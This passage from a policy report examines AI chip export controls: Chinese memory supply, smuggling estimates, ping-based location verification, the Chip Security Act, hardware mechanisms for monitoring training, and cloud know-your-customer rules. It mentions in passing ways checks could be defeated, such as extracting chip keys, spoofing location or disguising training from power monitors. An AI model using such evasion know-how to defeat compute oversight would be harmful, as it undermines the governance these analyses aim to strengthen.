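| Both doubled | 960,000 | 2.2 million | 5.4% | 4% |

SMIC could probably supply the processors. The extra 720,000 chips in the last row would take fewer than 2,000 wafers a month, assuming 400-square-millimetre dies and the lower of the two yields from the previous section.

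Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple its HBM output, and Epoch AI's figures for 2028 already include some improvement. CXMT has more room to grow by expanding capacity than by improving yield. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that it will use only 20% of its wafers for HBM in 2028, so it could double its HBM output by switching another 20% from ordinary memory, if it had the machines to stack the additional chips.

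### What would show that the chokepoint had gone?

Forecasters have already been wrong about the total number of chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but IDC counted 572,000 shipments in the first half of the year. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM lasted longer than they predicted, and the 950PR didn't need any of it. Their forecast for Chinese HBM has held up better. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000 950DTs. If anything, both figures now look high.

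Patel and colleagues also thought China could eventually make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. Twenty million stacks would be enough for five million 950DTs, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, but about 2.5% of Nvidia's expected output. The two groups disagree about how fast Chinese production will grow, but neither expects it to bring Huawei close to Nvidia in the next two years.

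The best evidence that HBM was no longer a chokepoint would come from the market. The price of HBM in Shenzhen would fall towards the price elsewhere, and Huawei would stop asking customers to find their own memory. Engineers who took apart new Ascends would find Chinese HBM stacks in most of them, with speeds close to SK Hynix's. Smaller designers such as Cambricon would also be able to buy HBM, and their output would be limited by the supply of processor dies instead. Samples and conference papers are much weaker evidence, because a company can produce samples at yields too low for commercial production.

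China could pass all these tests and still have far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei's weak processors to hold China back more and more from 2028, as memory becomes easier to get. The controls on HBM would then limit China's output less, and keeping EUV machines out of its foundries would matter more.

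## Tracking where chips are when many firms make them

Controls on foundries and memory limit how many accelerators China can make, but they don't stop a company in Malaysia from buying finished chips legally and then reselling them to Shenzhen. To catch such sales, BIS has to find out where chips are long after their export, and it has very limited resources for this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale, by inspecting it in person or by having it send evidence over the internet.

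### How much compute do smugglers move?

The earlier estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods. The first uses indictments and news reports from outside China about chips that never reached their stated buyers, and gives a middle estimate of 530,000. The second uses journalists' counts of dealers inside China and the size of their deals, and gives 700,000.

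Public allegations of smuggling add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling has come to light, and it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. That guess is the main reason its estimate has such a wide range. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions. One is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold far fewer chips than it imported.

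The other is the largest US prosecution so far. Prosecutors indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, although other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the total did. The other American cases on the list are much smaller. They involve 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China, about 1,600 in the ALX Solutions case, and 400 older A100s in the Janford Realtor case.

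*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimate is similar, at 466,000 chips. The total is higher in H100-equivalents because roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's faster Blackwell models.

Smuggling continues. In September 2026 the research group C4ADS (2026) mapped routes still in use, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. On 3 December Jensen Huang, again Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

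### How a ping limits a chip's distance

GPS is a poor way to locate an accelerator, because satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative, which the think tank IAPS proposed in 2024, uses the time a message takes to travel. It works in four steps:

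1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and gives the matching public key to whoever will run the checks.
2. A trusted server, known as a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock, uses the public key to confirm which chip answered, and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

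Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur checks a chip that should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 300 kilometres away. Light needs at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip. If indirect cables and signing the reply add another 3, the landmark measures 6 milliseconds, which means the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 25 milliseconds, and one from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, would take at least 19. The measurement therefore rules out China, but not Singapore or much of Sumatra.

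A slow answer is less informative. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Extra delay can only make a chip look further away, so the owner of a chip in Malaysia has an incentive to let it answer quickly. Persistently slow answers are therefore a reason to investigate.

Landmarks need to be close to the chip because real networks are much slower than light in a straight fibre. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which signals take six times the theoretical minimum. At that speed, a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and the chip in Johor would take 18 milliseconds, which would show only that the chip was within 1,800 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and only just exclude Hainan. A round trip from a landmark in Singapore, about 25 kilometres from the chip, would take 1.5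 milliseconds and place the chip within 150 kilometres.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is the most careful public assessment of these methods. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared pings with physical inspections, inspections by video or post, inventory software and other ways of locating a device. They judged each method on its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and pings and physical inspections did best.

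These two methods complement each other. Inspectors can't visit every rack each week, but landmarks can be used to check chips daily between visits. Inspections are still needed to see a chip and read its serial number. A case in Epoch AI's list illustrates why repeat checks matter. A broker arranged an order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still counts these chips among those allegedly diverted.

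CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on its leads. In a companion analysis, CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections and concluded that a few inspections would be enough to supplement them. The advantage of pings grows as exporters ship more chips, because one landmark can serve a whole region, while each new site adds to inspectors' travel.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had put a simple software version at under $1 million. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This excludes adapting chips, keeping records and investigating leads, which probably cost more than the servers. Even so, the sum is small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case.

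The researchers think the shortcomings have had too little attention. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. The article also notes that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

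One difficulty is that a landmark locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, a method that recognised the right chip up to 100% of the time in small tests.

A chip may also fail to respond to a ping. It could be in China, but it could also be broken, in storage or on a network its owner has deliberately cut off from the internet. CSET therefore values pings for producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, and doesn't present them as proof of a crime.

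CSET's advice on who should be responsible for tracking chips matters most in a market with many sellers. CSET would let each company choose its own method at first, and BIS could later require the best one. But it wants one body to know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, however many times the chip changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest, since a designer that profits from a sale has a reason not to check closely where the chips went.

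### Nvidia's own tracking tool

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026), the free tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into BIS audits. The software assesses location from communication delays and data reported by the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

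Nvidia has given no start date and has not said what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. Voltgrid News also reports that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports the tool relies on. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the previous generation, which includes the H100. Those chips will stay useful for years, but the tool can't produce the same evidence for them.

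Nvidia supplies both the chips and the checking software, so the scheme also lacks the independence that CSET recommends, although BIS can audit the records. The scheme covers only Nvidia's products, so a neocloud that also rents out AMD chips could use it to account for only part of its hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would apply to every vendor. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 covers export classes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These classes are for chips that exceed BIS's performance limits and computers that contain them, so the bill would cover AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

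The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) examines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would choose what to accept. Pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify. Exporters would have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, or when they had evidence of tampering.

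The table compares the deadlines in the two versions, using the passages Rehman quotes. The last column assumes the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
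| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who has no legal training and supports the bill's aims, objects to these delays and to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare for it. She also wants Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which the March text allows but does not require.

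The bill bars the Commerce Department from requiring a kill switch or a function that disables a chip outside an approved area, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The group also says ping software would not reveal which models a chip trains or what data it processes.

Lawmakers moved the bill into the annual defence package in July 2026, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year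 for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but legislators had not released the final text as of 4 December.

### Can the industry do it?

The American chip industry's trade association, SIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

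Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but Nvidia's announcement later that month supports him. The company could hardly require its customers to use a tool it considered infeasible. The announcement doesn't answer SIA's objection for its other members, though. Nvidia has the staff and money to maintain tracking software for millions of chips, whereas a start-up selling its first accelerator might have neither.

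Other critics doubt that the data will be worth collecting. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with links to China. The think tank R Street complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that putting the bill into the defence package has prevented proper debate about it.

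The objection about intermediaries is correct about renting. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who is using it and for what purpose. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without anyone moving them, and a ping would correctly confirm that they were there. But location checks can still help with smuggling, which is a separate problem.

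### What each extra vendor adds

Chip designers can share much of a ping system. A landmark only has to send random numbers, time the answers and check signatures, and it can do this for any chip that uses the same format. If ten designers each built their own network at IAPS's estimated cost, they would spend a total of $25 million to $125 million a year. One shared network would cost a tenth of that and would probably have more landmarks close to any given chip.

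The work on the chips is harder to share. Each designer has to store keys securely during manufacture, write firmware that responds quickly, and keep both working through several generations of hardware. Firmware written for Nvidia's chips does not work on AMD's. Engineers have also not settled on one method. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which nearby machines regularly confirm one another's presence, so that a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. It finds that the best choice depends on how precise the location must be and on each method's price, power use and effect on performance. In a data centre with several vendors' chips, the alternative would work fully only if the vendors agreed on a common protocol.

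An advantage of separate keys is that if someone compromised one designer's keys, BIS could still trust the answers from other designers' chips. A fault in a single system used by all designers would affect every chip. It therefore makes sense for designers to share a message format but guard their own keys.

Vendors also need to agree on how long a chip can go without responding before they report it. Suppose a designer has 500,000 chips abroad and 1% of them don't respond in a given month because of faults, maintenance or bad connections. That would produce 5,000 alerts, more than all the chips in the three smaller American prosecutions combined. If one vendor reports a chip after a day without a response and another waits a month, BIS can't tell whether the first vendor's chips are smuggled more often or its software just reports them sooner. A regulator with few investigators would lose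 much of the benefit of tracking.

Chips are hard to track through customer records even with one designer, because Nvidia usually doesn't assemble or sell the finished server. As Feldgoise explained in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), a server company may sell to someone it believes is a legitimate buyer but who is actually in China. The designer may know only that it supplied the server company. The server company has the record of the next sale, and a distributor in another country may have the record of the one after that.

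More chip designers need not make tracking much harder, because they often use the same server companies. According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), in 2025 US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. These devices work regardless of who designed the chip. BIS could likewise collect sales records for several brands from a single server maker, as long as everyone used the same format for chip identities.

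A common standard would thus remove most of the extra work that each additional American vendor creates. It would also keep smugglers from favouring the brand with the weakest checks. The Chip Security Act allows such a standard but does not guarantee it, because Commerce could accept pings from Nvidia, audits from AMD and written statements from a third vendor. That would be easier for small vendors, but BIS would receive evidence of very uneven quality.

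### Chips that cloud companies keep

Google and Amazon design accelerators that mostly stay in their own data centres. Google knows where it has installed its TPUs, and no distributor handles them. Stealing enough of them to build a cluster would be much harder than buying servers through a front company. Audits of a few large sites could check most of these chips, and location pings would add relatively little.

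The March text also applies only to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Google would need a security mechanism on a TPU it sent to its own data centre in Singapore, but not on one it kept in Oregon. Google also sells TPUs to outside customers, so chips of the same design can stay in its buildings or leave them. For the TPUs it sells abroad, Google would need the same keys and records as Nvidia.

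When chips stay with a cloud company, regulators usually need to check who is using them, not where they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that rented compute is more than sufficient for training frontier models and that customers don't need physical access to the chips. BIS could find out where a TPU was from Google's inventory, but it would need Google's customer records to learn who was using it.

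### Chinese chips

Huawei has no reason to put American cryptographic keys for location tracking in its Ascend chips, and the US government has no practical way to force it to. This hardly matters for export controls, because they aim to keep American technology out of China, and Huawei already wants its Ascend chips to be used there.

An international limit on AI development, such as the halt that Barnett and Scher propose, would require inspectors to find large clusters of any make. China would have to run a comparable tracking scheme or accept a joint one, and its past reaction suggests that this would be difficult to negotiate. In 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20 because the chip allegedly allowed location tracking and remote shutdown, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

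Rehman argues that an American registry of exported chips could later help verify a treaty. It would give inspectors a list of hardware to look for, and Nvidia's chips still provide most of the world's AI compute. But the list would leave out the roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Inspectors would have to find those through factory records, power use and visits to data centres.

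## Building usage limits and reporting into chips from several vendors

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but it cannot show what the chip is computing or for whom. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip to report or limit how people use it. Most exist only as designs or small prototypes. A government that adopted one would need it to work on Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

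### Licences, link limits, workload records and flexible guarantees

An offline licence is a digital permit that a chip needs to keep working. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe licences that expire after a set amount of computation, so the owner has to keep asking a regulator for new ones. Expiry matters because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a "stop" command, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They also consider licences from several governments. No government could shut down a chip alone if any of the others could license it, and requiring a majority to sign would keep a single government from approving a dangerous training run.

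Limits on the links between chips would restrict large training runs without affecting most inference. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer links a group of chips so that they exchange data quickly with one another but slowly with anything outside the group. With an "adjustable cap", a regulator can change the maximum number of other chips each chip can connect to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips whose outside connection is fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for training.

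Training a model across several groups of chips requires each group to send far more data than serving users does. Suppose each of the 128 chips in a group produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up 200 bytes once packaged for the user. The group then sends about 26 megabytes a second. If several such groups trained a model with 50 billion weights together, each might have to send 100 gigabytes of corrections at every step, which would take more than an hour at that rate. Large clusters normally complete a step in seconds. However, researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication, so a limit that works now may later be too loose.

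Workload records document a chip's activity without restricting it. The chip measures its activity, signs the result with a secret key and gives the record to its owner, who can show it to an inspector. Chips can also combine their records into a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained the model.

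To show that no secret training took place, the records must also account for nearly all of the available chip time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for only 6.9 million, the missing 4% would allow about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. That is far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but two years of such gaps would slightly exceed it.

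Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. Engineers would seal each accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could produce workload records, check licences or enforce link limits, and its rules could be updated as AI changes. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the accelerator unless the owner installed an update every three months.

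| Mechanism | What it measures | Who holds the keys | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Computation since the last licence | One or more governments sign the licences | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Link limit | Which chips are connected, or how fast | Each chip has an identity key, and a regulator approves changes | The chip cuts its links or stops working |
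| Workload record | Operations, running time and possibly data and code | The chip holds the signing key, and the inspector has the matching public key | An inspector finds a false or missing record |
| Flexible guarantee | Any of the above | The guarantee processor holds the signing key, and agreed parties approve new rules | The processor blocks the work, and tampering erases its keys and can destroy the accelerator |

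Who approves new rules is a political choice. The approver could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of rival states, and the hardware could be the same in each case.

### What vendors' chips already contain

Chip companies already sell some of the necessary parts, because customers want to keep their data and models secret from cloud providers. Secure boot stops a chip from running basic software that its manufacturer has not signed. Attestation produces a signed report of what the chip is running. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work and uses attestation to show that only the approved program can read it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British company Graphcore have all introduced or announced some form of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in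 a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

These features were not designed to supervise large training runs. The H100 can encrypt data it exchanges with the server's main processor, but not data sent over the faster direct links between GPUs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that in April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked only within one server. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's direct links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's total, so the loss of speed is not the main obstacle.

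Amazon puts much of its security in the network card. Its Nitro system uses cards to separate customers who share a machine. Amazon also fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so it could monitor traffic from the Nvidia chips without changing them.

The larger problem is that these features are incompatible. Each manufacturer signs the software for its own chips, so a regulator would need every manufacturer's help to install one monitoring program everywhere. Data centres also have different network layouts and management tools, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could adapt the existing tools to every combination. Even a sealed enclosure would suit some systems better than others. In one of Nvidia's racks, spare chips could take over from one that failed, but a failed TPU causes more trouble because each TPU passes data to its neighbours.

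Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features would withstand a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' chips, and a manufacturer can't repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip. But Petrie and Aarne think software that relies on confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat it.

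### Covering mixed hardware

Chip designers could agree to build the same small security processor into their chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two designs that anyone can inspect. A regulator would then read records in one format, and a start-up could copy the design instead of inventing one. But there is no standard yet for protecting AI chips against tampering.

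Using several manufacturers could even make such a system more trustworthy. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree, so that a hidden fault in one could not determine the outcome.

The monitoring function could also be put in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make nearly all HBM, so this could cover Nvidia, Google and AMD without separate changes to each accelerator. However, today's memory stacks have little or no computing ability, and this approach would not cover Huawei's 950PR, which appears to use no HBM.

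A device outside the chip avoids many of these problems because it can treat the accelerator as a sealed box. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one for the point where a data centre's network meets the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The device calculates a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves.
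2. It sends only the fingerprints to the inspector, over an optical line that the operator can watch to make sure nothing else gets out.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the centre handled. Cankaya and colleagues intend the design for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet shown that the design works at that scale. It can't detect work that stays inside the building, so its purpose is to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results.

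The inspector must still check whether the data match the declared work, usually by repeating part of it. If the operator uses several kinds of chip, the inspector might have to buy and trust every kind. Baker and colleagues propose that operators instead convert their code to run on hardware the inspector trusts. Portable software would therefore make this check easier, although it also makes some controls easier to evade. But ported code doesn't give identical results, so the inspector would have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

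Electrical measurements are another option. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work and raised an alarm when the current differed from them. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

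The experiment used one chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights. At the same rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would need to combine the signals or set a much stricter rule. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work, since errors in the recordings can make the monitor miss training without any warning. Every new type of chip would probably need its own recordings, though a program trained on several types might avoid this. Kimpson cites another 2026 study that used the chips' own readings to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but it did much worse against some attempts to disguise the work.

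Inspectors could also check the data centre directly. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give them continuous access to declared sites and let them restrict the number formats that chips could use and the links between chips. If they still couldn't rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. These measures work equally well for a TPU and an Ascend. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

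Inspectors have to know about a site before they can check it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that, as violations came to require less computing capacity, finding hidden capacity would be the first task to fail. It reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who can report a secret project whatever chips it uses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret, though AI could reduce the number of people needed.

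For an agreement signed in the next year or two, inspections and external devices are more realistic than functions built into the chips. They can cover chips already in use, and they don't require Huawei to install an American design or Nvidia to install a Chinese one. Built-in functions could later make the checks more precise and less intrusive.

### Would buyers choose chips without these functions?

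A customer who can choose between similar chips has little reason to pick one that a foreign government could monitor or switch off. Nvidia faced this problem in 2025, although it had not announced any such function. China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chip and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, a hidden means of access that could serve as a remote "kill switch" (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*).

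Nvidia denied the allegation and opposed the idea itself. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," the company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He compared such functions to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip for which the US government would have held spare keys. The statement was also aimed at US lawmakers, one of whom had proposed location checks and limits on where chips could start up. Nvidia said it preferred software features that users control, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

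Nvidia's security argument is strongest against licences and other functions that can disable a chip. Anyone who stole the signing keys, or took control of the office that issued licences, could threaten thousands of data centres at once. Workload records are less risky because they can't stop a chip, though they could expose a customer's secrets. Nvidia has since accepted limited reporting by requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its location software.

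The H20 dispute is only moderate evidence that customers would switch, because Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But it does show how easily a government can use the suspicion of remote control against a foreign supplier, and a real licensing system would make that much easier.

A rule that covered every vendor would solve part of the problem. If the United States required the same usage limits and reporting on all exported accelerators, a buyer in Malaysia could not avoid them by replacing Nvidia's chips with AMD's, and neither company would lose sales to the other because of the requirement.

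Such a rule would not bind Huawei, which could advertise that its chips have no American controls. For now Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers, so most large buyers would probably accept the function rather than go without. More buyers might choose Huawei if its production grew. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that, in return for adding the function, Washington might allow companies to sell licensed chips to customers who otherwise could not buy any. Without the restricted Nvidia chips, these customers would have no Nvidia chips. But if the restrictions failed, the United States would have supplied compute it meant to withhold. This is a good reason to use the restrictions to supplement export controls, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends.

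An agreement between the United States and China could also cover Huawei. Each government would then need to trust the other's chips, and would probably reject a licence that only the other could withhold. Even a jointly controlled system would not be permanent, because a country with its own chip factories could start making accelerators without the built-in controls.

### Replacing the chips already in use

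Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without them in frontier AI development. The estimate allows one to four years to add the guarantees to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive. If designers had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if chip sales grew more slowly, because old chips would stay useful for longer.

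Governments could pay to replace chips sooner, but this would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, about five times as many.

Updating existing chips would be much quicker than building new hardware. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic licensing system within a year, if the chips had secure boot, protected memory and a way to stop owners from reinstalling old firmware. The manufacturer of each kind of chip would have to cooperate, and the system would be less secure than one built into new hardware. Replacing network cards would need less help from chip designers, but large cloud companies would have to give up systems built around their own cards.

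The absolute amount of compute in older chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world's AI compute kept doubling every nine months, chips made before a new rule would account for only about a sixteenth of it after three years, but they would still provide as much compute as the whole world had when the rule began. Someone who gathered a small part of these chips could train a model as powerful as today's, probably at lower cost because training methods improve. Built-in functions could therefore help govern the most advanced models of the 2030s, but they would do little to stop others from reproducing today's models on old chips.

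## Know-your-customer rules and the market for rented compute

Functions built into chips would take years to spread, but a company that rents out accelerators can identify its customers now. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires it to, much as banks must check who opens an account. Such rules matter for AI because a developer can train a model on rented chips in a country where it has no staff.

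### Why renting escaped the export controls

American export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross borders. If a Chinese company buys an H100, shipping it to China requires a licence. If the company instead rents the same chip in a Malaysian data centre, it sends its code and data over the internet and gets back a trained model, while the chip stays in Malaysia.

BIS accepted this reasoning in a January 2009 opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that foreign customers could use programs on American servers remotely without any export taking place, as long as they couldn't download the code.

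The opinions stayed in force after the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on a processor it could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

### Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing in January 2024, based on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented American servers and a 2023 order by President Biden that added AI. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify each foreign customer's identity, record its address, means of payment and internet addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

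The department had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which had called for the reports on AI training. Even a finished rule would have closed only part of the gap. It would mainly have required American cloud companies and their resellers to identify customers, not to refuse them. A Singaporean company renting out its own Nvidia chips would have had no duties under it.

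Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required Chinese chip buyers to screen their customers, which is also a KYC condition. Chinese cloud companies must therefore enforce an American rule inside China, where BIS has few ways to check that they do. So few H200s are on the mainland that the condition has hardly been tested, and it does not cover chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

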